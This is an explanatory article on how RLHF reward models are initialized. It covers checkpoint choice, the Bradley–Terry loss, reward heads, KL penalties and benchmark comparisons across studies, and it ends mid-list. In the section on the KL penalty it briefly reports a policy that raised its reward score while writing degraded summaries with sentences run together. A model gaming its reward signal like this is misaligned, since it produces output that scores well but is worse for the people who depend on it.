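# How Reward Models Are Initialized: Starting Checkpoints and Preference-Model Pretraining

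## What is a reward model, and what does it start from?

A reward model is a language model that outputs a number instead of text. Given a prompt and a response, it returns a score that estimates how highly people would rate the response. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training chatbots. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. One training run may produce a million or so responses, too many for any team of raters to read, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments, train a reward model to predict them, and use its scores in place of human ratings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, the language model that writes the responses, so that its responses score higher.

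Developers use reward models to score qualities that have no answer key, such as clarity or tact. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, they can reward correct answers directly, without a reward model.

Developers start a reward model from an existing language model. Judging an answer requires language skills and some knowledge of the subject, and a dataset of perhaps a hundred thousand human comparisons is far too small to provide either.

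### The stages of a language model

Developers train a language model in stages and save a checkpoint after each one. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base checkpoint continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

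The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still predicts the next token, but in example conversations that show how an assistant should reply. The result is the SFT checkpoint. The last stage is preference training, reinforcement learning, or both. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular form of preference training, makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the other, without a separate reward model. The final result is the chat checkpoint, which many developers label "instruct".

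The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter model went through 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on mathematics, code and question answering, then another 100 billion that taught it to handle long documents. All this took about 47 days, while SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning together took about nine, so pretraining accounts for most of the computing time behind any of these checkpoints.

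These stages can overlap. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in midtraining, so their base checkpoint was already trained on some of what SFT teaches. Developers also sometimes reorder or skip stages. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training alters language models, lists Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO, and a version of Olmo 3 7B trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base checkpoint.

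Outsiders can also start only from the checkpoints a developer publishes. The same study could follow the change stage by stage in OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 because their developers released intermediate checkpoints. For Qwen3 8B, it compared only the base and final checkpoints, and Qwen3 32B has no public base checkpoint.

### From checkpoint to reward model

A language model ends in a layer that converts its last hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The hidden state is a list of several thousand numbers that represents the text so far. To make a reward model, the developer replaces this final layer with a reward head. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this change for OpenAI's InstructGPT. The head is a single linear layer that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight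 and adds up the results. Its weights start out random because the original model has no equivalent layer to copy them from.

The developer then feeds in the prompt and the response together and reads the score at the last token. In these models, the hidden state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last position takes in the whole response. The sample code in Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, finds the last non-padding token and passes its hidden state to the head.

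Training usually updates all the weights, but only the head is new. In a model with seven billion weights and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the head accounts for less than one weight in a million. Everything else comes from the checkpoint, including its vocabulary, factual knowledge and leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two model families on identical preference data and found that the two families' reward models still favored different kinds of values.

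Training is also short, usually a single epoch, or one pass through the data. Ouyang and colleagues found that with further passes the model quickly overfit, memorizing the training comparisons and doing worse on new ones. Their labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses yield 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfit even within one pass because it trained on the same responses repeatedly. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step.

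The one-epoch rule may be too strict. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models under controlled conditions, and eight of the eighteen best had trained for two epochs.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The usual training example is a comparison pair: one prompt with two responses, of which a person has marked one as better. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first response to the second:

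P(good preferred to bad) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

Here r_good and r_bad are the scores of the better and the worse response. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

If a fresh head gives both responses the same score, the probability is one half and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. In practice, a random head will not score them exactly the same, so the average loss tends to start a little higher. If training moves the scores to 1.2 for the better response and 0.2 for the worse, the probability rises to 0.731 and the loss falls to 0.313. If those two scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.313.

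The strength of the correction equals the probability that the model assigns to the wrong choice. It is 0.269 in the first case and 0.731 in the second, so pairs that the model gets wrong move the weights most.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the result. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and raw scores from two reward models are not comparable. Developers often fix the zero point afterwards. For example, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that responses written by their labelers averaged zero.

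### A reproduction in detail

Papers on RLHF often leave out small decisions that affect the result. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a 2020 OpenAI system for summarizing Reddit posts and documented more than twenty such details in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They used open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

Each reward model started from the SFT checkpoint of the same size. The researchers drew the head's weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), where d is the length of the hidden state. When d is 4,096, the standard deviation is about 0.016. This scaling keeps the initial scores moderate at any model width. OpenAI's paper printed 1/(d + 1), which Huang and colleagues call a typo after checking the original code. The paper may have given the variance, which is the square of the standard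 deviation. A developer who used the printed value as the standard deviation would start with head weights about 64 times too small when d is 4,096.

They then trained the models for one epoch on 92,858 comparison pairs, with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) disabled. On validation pairs, the smallest model picked the summary that people preferred 62.8% of the time, and the largest did so 68.9% of the time. The standard deviation across four random seeds was at most 0.4 percentage points, which suggests that the head's random starting values had little effect in this setting.

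Every response ended with a special end-of-text token, and the reward model's score was read only at that token. The loss didn't include the scores at earlier positions, so the model wasn't trained to make them meaningful. Huang and colleagues found that these earlier scores were almost always negative. In one summary, the score was −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the last. A response that never reached its end token had no valid score, so the researchers gave it a fixed −1 in reinforcement learning, which also taught the policy to finish within the length limit.

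### What the score is for

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The standard algorithm in this literature is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The policy usually starts from the SFT checkpoint, and the reward includes a penalty for drifting away from it:

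reward = score − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the SFT checkpoint)

The average of the logarithm over responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. This is why the penalty is called the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues set β to 0.05, so a response loses one point if the policy has become e^20 times as likely to write it as the SFT checkpoint was.

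The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs drifted very far, to KL values of about 50 and 85. Even after the penalty, they earned higher rewards than the other runs, but GPT-3.5, as the judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces.

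Even with the penalty, small errors in the score can have large effects. The policy that would maximize this reward multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1, a formula Christian and colleagues use in their analysis. With β at 0.05, a score advantage of only 0.1 would multiply a response's odds against its rival by about 7.4. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula explains why a slight preference that the reward model inherited from its checkpoint could become a noticeable pattern in the policy's responses.

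A simpler way to use the score is best-of-n sampling, which needs no further training. The policy writes n responses to the same prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This takes roughly n times as much compute per answer, but it tests fairly directly how well the reward model scores responses.

PPO also needs a value model, which estimates, at each token of an unfinished response, what the final reward will be. The algorithm then credits each token according to whether that estimate went up or down. Because a value model, like a reward model, outputs one number per position, developers have often initialized it from the reward model, as Ouyang et al. and Huang et al. did. This worked for short summaries and chat replies.

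Starting PPO's value model from a reward model failed on long chains of reasoning. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) traced the failure to the reward model's untrained scores at early positions. A reward model tends to give unfinished text low scores, which rise as the response nears its end. When these scores are used as forecasts of the final reward, the rise looks like steady progress, and early tokens get the most credit. The policy then learns to favor early tokens and writes shorter and shorter responses, which ruins its reasoning.

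Their remedy was to train the value model first, on responses from a fixed policy, until it predicted the final rewards well. Together with a second change, which kept the reward signal from fading over long responses, this raised PPO's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, from 5.6 to 49.0. These results suggest that a checkpoint suited to one task can be a poor starting point for a very similar one. *VAPO* (2025), a later training method for reasoning models, uses the same remedy.

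### How developers test reward models

The basic measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparison pairs in which it scores the better response higher. Guessing gives 50%, and 100% is not a realistic target because people disagree. The labelers for InstructGPT agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models that reached 72.4% on labelers whose judgments were in the training data and 69.6% on other labelers. The models matched a labeler's choice about as often as another labeler would have.

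Developers who each measure accuracy on their own data cannot compare their models, so public benchmarks appeared. The first, RewardBench (2024), uses pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. Leading models came to score so high on it that Malik and colleagues built a harder successor, RewardBench 2. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as avoiding a certain letter), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties", where several answers are equally right. Outside the ties domain, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

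Developers ultimately care about the policy, and a reward model's benchmark score is a good guide to its usefulness in best-of-N sampling but a poor one in PPO. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and performance on other tasks. They also ran PPO with 17 reward models. Very weak ones gave worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the top scorers did badly in PPO because they came from a different starting checkpoint than the policy. A study that reports only accuracy therefore does not show whether its reward model would train a better policy. Most studies of initialization report accuracy because a full reinforcement learning run for every candidate is expensive.

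Anyone building a reward model makes three decisions before the final training on human comparisons. The first is which model family to use and whether to start from a base, SFT or chat checkpoint. The second is whether to add an intermediate stage, preference-model pretraining (PMP), which trains the model on a very large set of comparisons, often taken from the web. The third is the reward model's size, and in particular whether it can be much smaller than the policy it scores.

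## Should a reward model start from a base, fine-tuned or chat checkpoint?

Developers have used all three. OpenAI's researchers started the reward model of their 2020 Reddit summarizer from the SFT checkpoint, which Malik and colleagues still describe as standard practice for a first reward model. The main text of the 2022 InstructGPT paper describes the same method, but according to its appendix, the final reward model started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on nine public datasets of question answering, reading comprehension and similar tasks. The researchers said they did this mostly for historical reasons and got similar results when starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT checkpoint.

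In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta started the reward model from chat checkpoints so that it would share the policy's knowledge. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta started from the pretrained checkpoint instead and gave no reason for the change. DeepSeek used SFT checkpoints, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

The 2025 examples below all start from chat checkpoints that another company published. They come from *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of human comparisons; *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a series of small open reward models; *Nemotron-Cascade*, a recipe for training reasoning models; and *ResponseRank*, a study of learning from how strongly people prefer a response. The most recent example, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), is a study whose reward models each learned from only 219 to 254 pairs.

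| Date | Source or system | Reward model's starting checkpoint | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI's Reddit summarizer | Its own supervised model | SFT |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | GPT-3 fine-tuned on public datasets | Base plus task training |
| July 2023 | *Llama 2* | Llama 2 chat checkpoints | Chat |
| July 2024 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Llama 3 pretrained checkpoint | Base |
| December 2024 | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | DeepSeek-V3 SFT checkpoints | SFT |
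| May 2025 | *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Chat |
| July 2025 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 Instruct; Qwen3 | Chat |
| December 2025 | *Nemotron-Cascade* | Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | Chat |
| December 2025 | *ResponseRank* | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Chat |
| October 2026 | *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* | Llama3-8B-SFT | SFT |

These choices partly reflect what was available. A lab that trains its own language model can use any of its intermediate checkpoints. Meta released Llama 3.1 only as base and Instruct models, so outsiders had to pick one of those or someone else's fine-tuned version. The table is therefore weak evidence about which starting checkpoint works best.

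The best starting checkpoint can also depend on the kind of reward model. The HelpSteer3 researchers started their ordinary reward models, which only output a number, from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. That checkpoint didn't work for their generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score, so they switched to a related model that already reasoned before answering.

### Six checkpoints from one base model

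In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) compared 40 models and also tested the effect of training stage directly. Few developers release checkpoints from several stages of one model's training, so the researchers used Tulu 3, an open post-training project from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base checkpoint with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and published the weights after each stage. The researchers added two other models built on the same base, Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Hermes 3, which Nous Research trained with SFT and DPO.

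The researchers had little preference data. They trained their Bradley–Terry models for one epoch on HelpSteer2-Preference, part of a collection that contains 10,000 pairs according to *Nemotron-Cascade*. At 64 pairs per update, that is at most about 160 updates. They searched over ten learning rates for each starting model, which makes the comparison fairer because settings that suit one checkpoint may not suit another. They saved the weights every 20 updates and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. They also trained a second kind of reward model, which predicts separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The main text does not specify which kind they used to compare stages.

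The scores below are percentages on the original RewardBench, whose 2,985 pairs fall into four categories. Chat contains fairly easy conversations, while Chat Hard contains pairs in which the worse response looks plausible. Safety tests when an assistant should refuse, and Reasoning is 69% coding and 31% mathematics. The overall score is the average of the four category scores.

| Starting checkpoint | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
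|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tulu 3 SFT | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3 DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3 final | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| Hermes 3 | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 81.1 |

The base checkpoint scored lowest, at 72.9, which is 11.3 points below the Tulu SFT checkpoint's 84.2. The paper reports this gain as "+15.5%", which is relative to the base checkpoint's score.

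Safety and Chat Hard account for about four fifths of the gap. On Chat, the reward model that started from the base checkpoint was only 1.4 points behind. Post-training did not help in every category, since the reward model that started from Hermes 3 scored 5.1 points lower on Reasoning than the one that started from the base checkpoint.

In the Tulu series, the score fell by 2.6 points after DPO and by another 1.4 after reinforcement learning. Nearly half of the total drop came from the Reasoning category, which surprised Ahrabian and colleagues because reinforcement learning is meant to improve mathematics. They suggest that these stages focus on human preferences and somewhat weaken other abilities. They also note that coding counts for more than mathematics in the Reasoning category. But they had only a few checkpoints and do not settle on a cause.

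### A second comparison with more data

In June 2025, Malik and colleagues published a similar comparison in their RewardBench 2 paper, using about 35 times as many preference pairs. They combined 270,000 pairs from Tulu 3, which GPT-4o had labeled, with 80,000 that the Skywork team had selected from existing datasets. For each starting checkpoint, they reported the best reward model across training settings and random seeds.

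| Starting checkpoint | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 72.0 | 36.2 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 54.1 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 SFT | 73.3 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 DPO | 75.2 | 38.8 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 final | 76.4 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
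| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B base | 69.9 | 36.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 73.3 |

Every reward model that started from a post-trained checkpoint scored higher than the one that started from the base checkpoint of the same family. The lead ranged from 3.3 points for Tulu SFT to 7.9 points for Llama Instruct within the Llama family, and it was 5.1 points for Qwen.

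About half of each Instruct checkpoint's lead over its base comes from the Ties domain, which has only 102 of the 1,865 prompts but counts for a sixth of the average. A reward model does well on Ties if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and doesn't strongly favor one correct answer over another. Without Ties, the Instruct lead would be 5.1 points for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen. On Safety, the reward model started from Qwen Instruct did worse than the one started from the Qwen base.

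Llama Instruct beat the Tulu SFT checkpoint by 4.6 points. The researchers did most of their early tuning on Tulu SFT, and picking the best of many runs tends to favor the checkpoint with the most runs, so Llama Instruct's true advantage may be somewhat larger.

### Do the stages after SFT hurt?

The base checkpoint was the worst start in both studies. The Tulu stages after SFT lowered the score by 4.0 points in the first study but raised it by half a point in the second.

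Much of this disagreement seems to come from differences between the benchmarks. Malik and colleagues also tested 17 of their reward models on the original RewardBench, including three that started from Tulu checkpoints and trained on the combined data. The one that started from the SFT checkpoint scored 85.9, and the two that started from the final checkpoint scored 83.7 and 81.6. These gaps of 2.2 and 4.3 points are close to the loss that Ahrabian and colleagues found. On RewardBench 2, the better of the two final-checkpoint models scored 68.5, about the same as the SFT model's 68.0. The three runs also differed in learning rate or number of epochs, so the starting checkpoint may not be the only cause of the differences in score.

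The scores on individual domains support the same conclusion. RewardBench 2 presents its Safety and Focus domains as improved versions of the first benchmark's Safety and Chat Hard. When the reward model started from the final Tulu checkpoint instead of the SFT one, Safety was 3.4 points lower and Focus 4.1 points lower, while their older counterparts were 1.4 and 5.2 points lower. Factuality, Precise instructions and Ties, which the first benchmark doesn't have, were all higher. Mathematics was also 3.8 points higher, but that is only seven of its 183 questions. DPO and reinforcement learning seem to have improved some of the reward model's skills and weakened others, so their effect on its overall score depends on how a benchmark weights those skills.

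Chance could explain the remaining differences. Two of the Llama Instruct runs had the same data, learning rate and number of epochs, yet scored 72.9 and 71.9 on RewardBench 2, so a half-point difference between Tulu stages means little. When Malik and colleagues used either preference dataset alone, the SFT start beat the two later checkpoints by only 0.7 to 1.5 points. Ahrabian and colleagues report a single score per checkpoint. In 2020, OpenAI's summarization researchers found that data order and the reward head's random starting values both affected results, and they trained models with three to ten seeds before choosing a reward model. With only about 160 updates, a difference of about a point between two starts could easily be due to chance, but an 11-point difference is very unlikely to be.

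Overlapping training data also complicates the Tulu comparison. Malik and colleagues trained a reward model from the DPO checkpoint, but the Allen Institute had already trained that checkpoint on much of the same Tulu preference data. The overlap could have helped the reward model or encouraged overfitting, and the scores don't show which. HelpSteer2-Preference avoids this problem only if the earlier training didn't use it.

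Llama Instruct's results are also hard to explain by training stage alone. Meta's post-training went well beyond SFT, but this checkpoint was the best Llama start in one study and a close second in the other. The two studies' results differ on the original RewardBench. The reward models that Malik and colleagues trained from Llama Instruct on the combined data scored 88.9 and 88.6, about three points above the one they trained from Tulu SFT, while Ahrabian and colleagues found Llama Instruct one point below Tulu SFT. Differences in preference data may explain this. Meta and the Allen Institute used different data and methods, and the quality of their post-training probably matters more than which stage came last.

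Starting the reward model from the SFT or the final Tulu checkpoint made little difference in PPO or best-of-16 sampling. PPO with the SFT-based reward model produced a policy that averaged 60.4 on nine tests, against 59.8 and 59.9 with the two reward models based on the final checkpoint. In best-of-16 sampling, the scores were 53.8 against 52.4 and 51.7. Starting from Llama Instruct gave better results in best-of-16 sampling, at about 56, but worse results in PPO, where its lineage did not match the policy's. A developer who has both an SFT and a later checkpoint from the policy's own lineage can reasonably use either.

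### Why might a base checkpoint do worse?

One possible reason is the data format. Preference data usually comes as conversations, with special markers for the start and end of each turn. An SFT checkpoint has already been trained on conversations with these markers, but a base checkpoint may not have been, in which case it would have to learn both the format and the preferences from the same few pairs.

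The base start scored 93.9% on Chat, and in the second study it beat the Tulu SFT start on mathematics, 61.2 to 57.9. If format were the main problem, the base start should have done badly on every kind of conversation. Format may still account for part of the gap. A cleaner test would train the base start once with the usual markers and once with plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant", but neither comparison of stages includes such a run.

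A better explanation is that SFT teaches things that the preference data leaves out. The HelpSteer2 annotators rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. None of these is about when to refuse a dangerous request. A reward model trained on this data has to get most of its information about when to refuse from its starting checkpoint, and SFT datasets for assistants usually contain refusals. This would explain why the reward model that started from the base checkpoint scored 20.2 points lower on Safety than the one that started from Tulu SFT.

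The second study fits this explanation. Malik and colleagues found that the Skywork data was particularly useful for safety, and when the training data included it, the base start was only 7.1 points behind on their Safety domain. The two safety tests differ, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a reward model can learn from preference data some of what it would otherwise inherit from SFT.

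### Does more preference data close the gap?

The amount of preference data probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Both used the same Llama base and Tulu SFT checkpoints, but one trained on roughly 10,000 pairs and the other on roughly 350,000. Guessing scores 50% on one benchmark and about 25% on the other, so it is fairer to compare how far each reward model scored above guessing than to compare raw points. The base start's margin over guessing was 67% of the SFT start's with the small dataset and 92% with the large one. Compared with the margin from starting at Llama Instruct, it rose from 69% to 83%.

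This is suggestive, but the benchmarks, kind of data and training settings changed along with the number of pairs. Ahrabian and colleagues warn that larger datasets might change how some models behave. A direct test would be to train reward models from base, SFT and chat checkpoints on growing subsets of one dataset, say from 10,000 to a million pairs, with several seeds each, and evaluate them all on the same benchmark.

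Differences between post-trained checkpoints seem more persistent. Malik and colleagues' best Llama Instruct reward model beat their best Tulu SFT one by 3.8 points when trained on the 80,000 Skywork pairs, 5.9 on the 270,000 Tulu pairs and 4.6 on both. The lead shows no sign of shrinking as data grows, at least over this range.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* extends the range to 26 million pairs, which people and language models curated together. Its reward model trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, and the one trained from Qwen3 8B scored 78.2. The two checkpoints come from different families, and none of the reward models in the series started from a base checkpoint, so the scores are weak evidence about training stages. They do show that the starting checkpoint still matters with a preference dataset this large.

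The same project shows how much the training data can affect the score. It scored 11.3 points higher than the 72.8 Malik and colleagues had reached from the same Llama Instruct checkpoint. That gap is larger than the 7.9 points between Malik and colleagues' base and Instruct starts. The training methods also differed, so the data may not explain the whole gap, but a developer with a fixed budget may well gain more from better comparisons than from a better checkpoint.

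More pairs help only if the labels are good. In an earlier version of the Skywork dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, but about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to overtake the previous best open one, which had 70 billion parameters. If Meta had a large supply of carefully labeled comparisons for Llama 3, starting from the base checkpoint may have done little harm. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't report a comparison that would settle this in its section on reward modeling.

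### Why did InstructGPT's researchers see no difference?

OpenAI's 2022 remark is a single clause that gives no numbers and doesn't specify which results were similar. It may still be correct, because the conditions were very different from those of the 2025 studies.

The InstructGPT researchers had far more preference data than Ahrabian and colleagues. The InstructGPT labelers ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs, for a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million before removing ties. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, so they provide less information than the same number of independent comparisons, but they were still plenty for a GPT-3 model to learn from.

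SFT datasets were also smaller in 2022. The InstructGPT demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts, while *Nemotron-Cascade* used 1.42 million examples for coding alone in the first of its two SFT stages. SFT in 2022 probably added less that was useful to a reward model, so skipping it would have done less harm.

Changes in pretraining, on their own, should have narrowed the gap between base and SFT starts since 2022. Recent base checkpoints have often been trained on material that once belonged to later stages, such as the instruction data in Olmo 3's midtraining. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that the pretraining data for its base checkpoint included a good deal of worked reasoning. If the gap has grown, other changes must have outweighed these.

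The tests also differed. OpenAI may have compared accuracy on held-out comparisons, which would have come from the same kinds of prompts and labelers as the training data. In one of the InstructGPT paper's side experiments, reward models agreed with labelers about as often as labelers agreed with each other. If the final reward model did as well, a better starting checkpoint could have improved its accuracy only slightly. RewardBench tests reward models on unfamiliar material, including safety cases that their preference data may barely cover, so what the checkpoint learned before reward training matters more.

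If OpenAI instead compared the policies after PPO, similar results would be even less surprising. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, reward models that matched the policy's lineage and training prompts did about equally well at any score from 49.8 to 68.5. The reward model they started from a Llama base checkpoint scored 64.9, which is within that range. They did not run PPO with it, so they didn't test whether its lower accuracy would produce a worse policy.

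## What changes with the choice of model family?

A developer who starts from a chat checkpoint still has to choose a model family. In December 2024, half of the top 30 reward models on the original RewardBench started from a Llama 3 model. Ahrabian and colleagues doubted that one family could be the best start for so many projects, so they compared it with the alternatives. Their results concern accuracy, but other research has found that the family also affects which answers a reward model favors when a question has no correct answer.

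### Forty starting checkpoints

Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 chat checkpoints of 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters from ten publishers. They trained each checkpoint on HelpSteer2 data in two ways: with the Bradley–Terry loss, and to predict the annotators' separate ratings, which they then combined into one score.

Larger models usually make better reward models, so the researchers split the checkpoints into three size groups and compared each checkpoint with the Llama model in its group. The table shows the best checkpoint in each group, with scores on the original RewardBench.

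| Size group | Method | Llama default | Best checkpoint | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3B (12 models) | Ratings | Llama 3.2 1B: 67.8 | Qwen2.5 1.5B: 78.6 | 10.8 |
| Under 3B | Bradley–Terry | Llama 3.2 1B: 55.6 | Gemma 2 2B: 69.9 | 14.3 |
| 3B to 6B (7 models) | Ratings | Llama 3.2 3B: 77.7 | Qwen2.5 3B: 80.8 | 3.1 |
| 3B to 6B | Bradley–Terry | Llama 3.2 3B: 56.9 | Qwen2.5 3B: 70.5 | 13.6 |
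| 6B and over (21 models) | Ratings | Llama 3.1 8B: 83.2 | Gemma 2 9B: 88.1 | 4.9 |
| 6B and over | Bradley–Terry | Llama 3.1 8B: 68.7 | Qwen2.5 7B: 76.1 | 7.4 |

The paper summarizes these gains as 3% to 14%, and the figures match percentage points. The best model in every row is a Qwen2.5 or Gemma 2 model. Size explains some of the advantage in the smallest group, where Gemma 2 2B has about twice as many parameters as Llama 3.2 1B, but it doesn't explain the Qwen wins in the other two groups, where the Qwen models are slightly smaller than the Llama models they beat. Picking the best of up to 21 candidates also favors lucky results, so a developer who repeated the experiment should expect somewhat smaller gains.

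The two largest gains come from Bradley–Terry runs in which the Llama model had learned very little. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B scored 55.6 and 56.9, where guessing would score 50. Bradley–Terry training was unstable on this small dataset. Falcon3 10B, for example, scored 85.9 with ratings but 57.7 with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the researchers report that the Bradley–Terry loss led to more overfitting. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 68.7 here, reached 88.9 on the same benchmark when Malik and colleagues trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on about 350,000 pairs. The large gains therefore probably show which checkpoints can learn from a few thousand comparisons, and are weaker evidence of which would be best with plenty of data.

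In the full results, the scores from the researchers' comparison of Tulu checkpoints at different training stages match those for the ratings method. With the Bradley–Terry loss, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct beat the Tulu SFT checkpoint by 6.6 points, consistent with Malik and colleagues' finding.

### Families differ more in profile than in average

With more data, Qwen's overall lead over Llama nearly disappeared. The best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were half a point apart on RewardBench 2. But Qwen led by about ten points on mathematics and Ties, and Llama led by about as much on Safety and Focus. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model even beat the one trained from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on mathematics, 71.6 to 69.9. Qwen's chat models are strong at mathematics, and the reward models seem to have kept that strength.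 A developer could reasonably choose Qwen for a mathematics tutor's reward model and Llama for a safety filter's.

A newer generation of a model family can be a worse starting checkpoint than the one before it. The *Nemotron-Cascade* team at Nvidia found that Qwen3 models consistently did worse as starting checkpoints than Qwen2.5 Instruct models of the same size. They suspected that their preference data did not suit models trained to reason at length before answering. Among the *Skywork-Reward-V2* models, the Qwen3 8B reward model also scored lower than the Llama 3.1 8B one on RewardBench 2. Nearly half of that gap came from the precise-instructions domain, where they scored 50.0 and 66.3 respectively, while their mathematics scores were almost level.

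Reward models that judge responses about images show the same kind of trade-off. *BaseReward* (2025) found that Qwen-VL checkpoints generally did better on benchmarks that include images, while Intern-VL checkpoints tended to do better on mostly textual ones. Text-only language models trained on the same text comparisons beat a Qwen vision-language model on text benchmarks, so a checkpoint that can process images isn't always the better choice.

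### Can a developer predict the best start?

Training a reward model from every candidate takes a lot of compute. The 40-model comparison took about 4,500 GPU-hours, even with small models and a small dataset. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore tested whether published benchmark results could be used to choose among candidates instead. They collected scores on more than 30 common benchmarks, along with each model's parameter count and number of pretraining tokens, and compared them with the reward models' accuracy.

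Scores on several benchmarks correlated at 0.8 or more with reward-model accuracy. The best predictor was ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, using examples people wrote to fool language models. This makes some sense, since a reward model also has to detect when a plausible text fails to answer the question.

A high correlation was still not enough to find the best checkpoints. The researchers measured this with coverage, the overlap between the top k models on a benchmark and the top k starting checkpoints:

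coverage at k = (number of models in both top-k lists) / k

If a benchmark's top five included two of the five best starting checkpoints, its coverage at k = 5 would be 0.4. Many benchmarks had coverage below 0.4 at k = 5 or below 0.7 at k = 10, and even the better ones had fairly low coverage near the top.

The spread of the scores may explain this. With the ratings method, they ran from 53.9 to 88.1, and almost any decent benchmark can separate a model at 55 from one at 85, which is enough to produce a high correlation. But the fifth- and eighth-best checkpoints were only 1.5 points apart, and a benchmark would have to measure very nearly the same skills as RewardBench to put them in the right order.

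Combining benchmarks worked better. The researchers fitted an elastic net, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and sets many of them to zero. It kept five features:

- MBPP+ and HumanEval+, which test coding;
- ToxiGen, which tests the recognition of toxic language;
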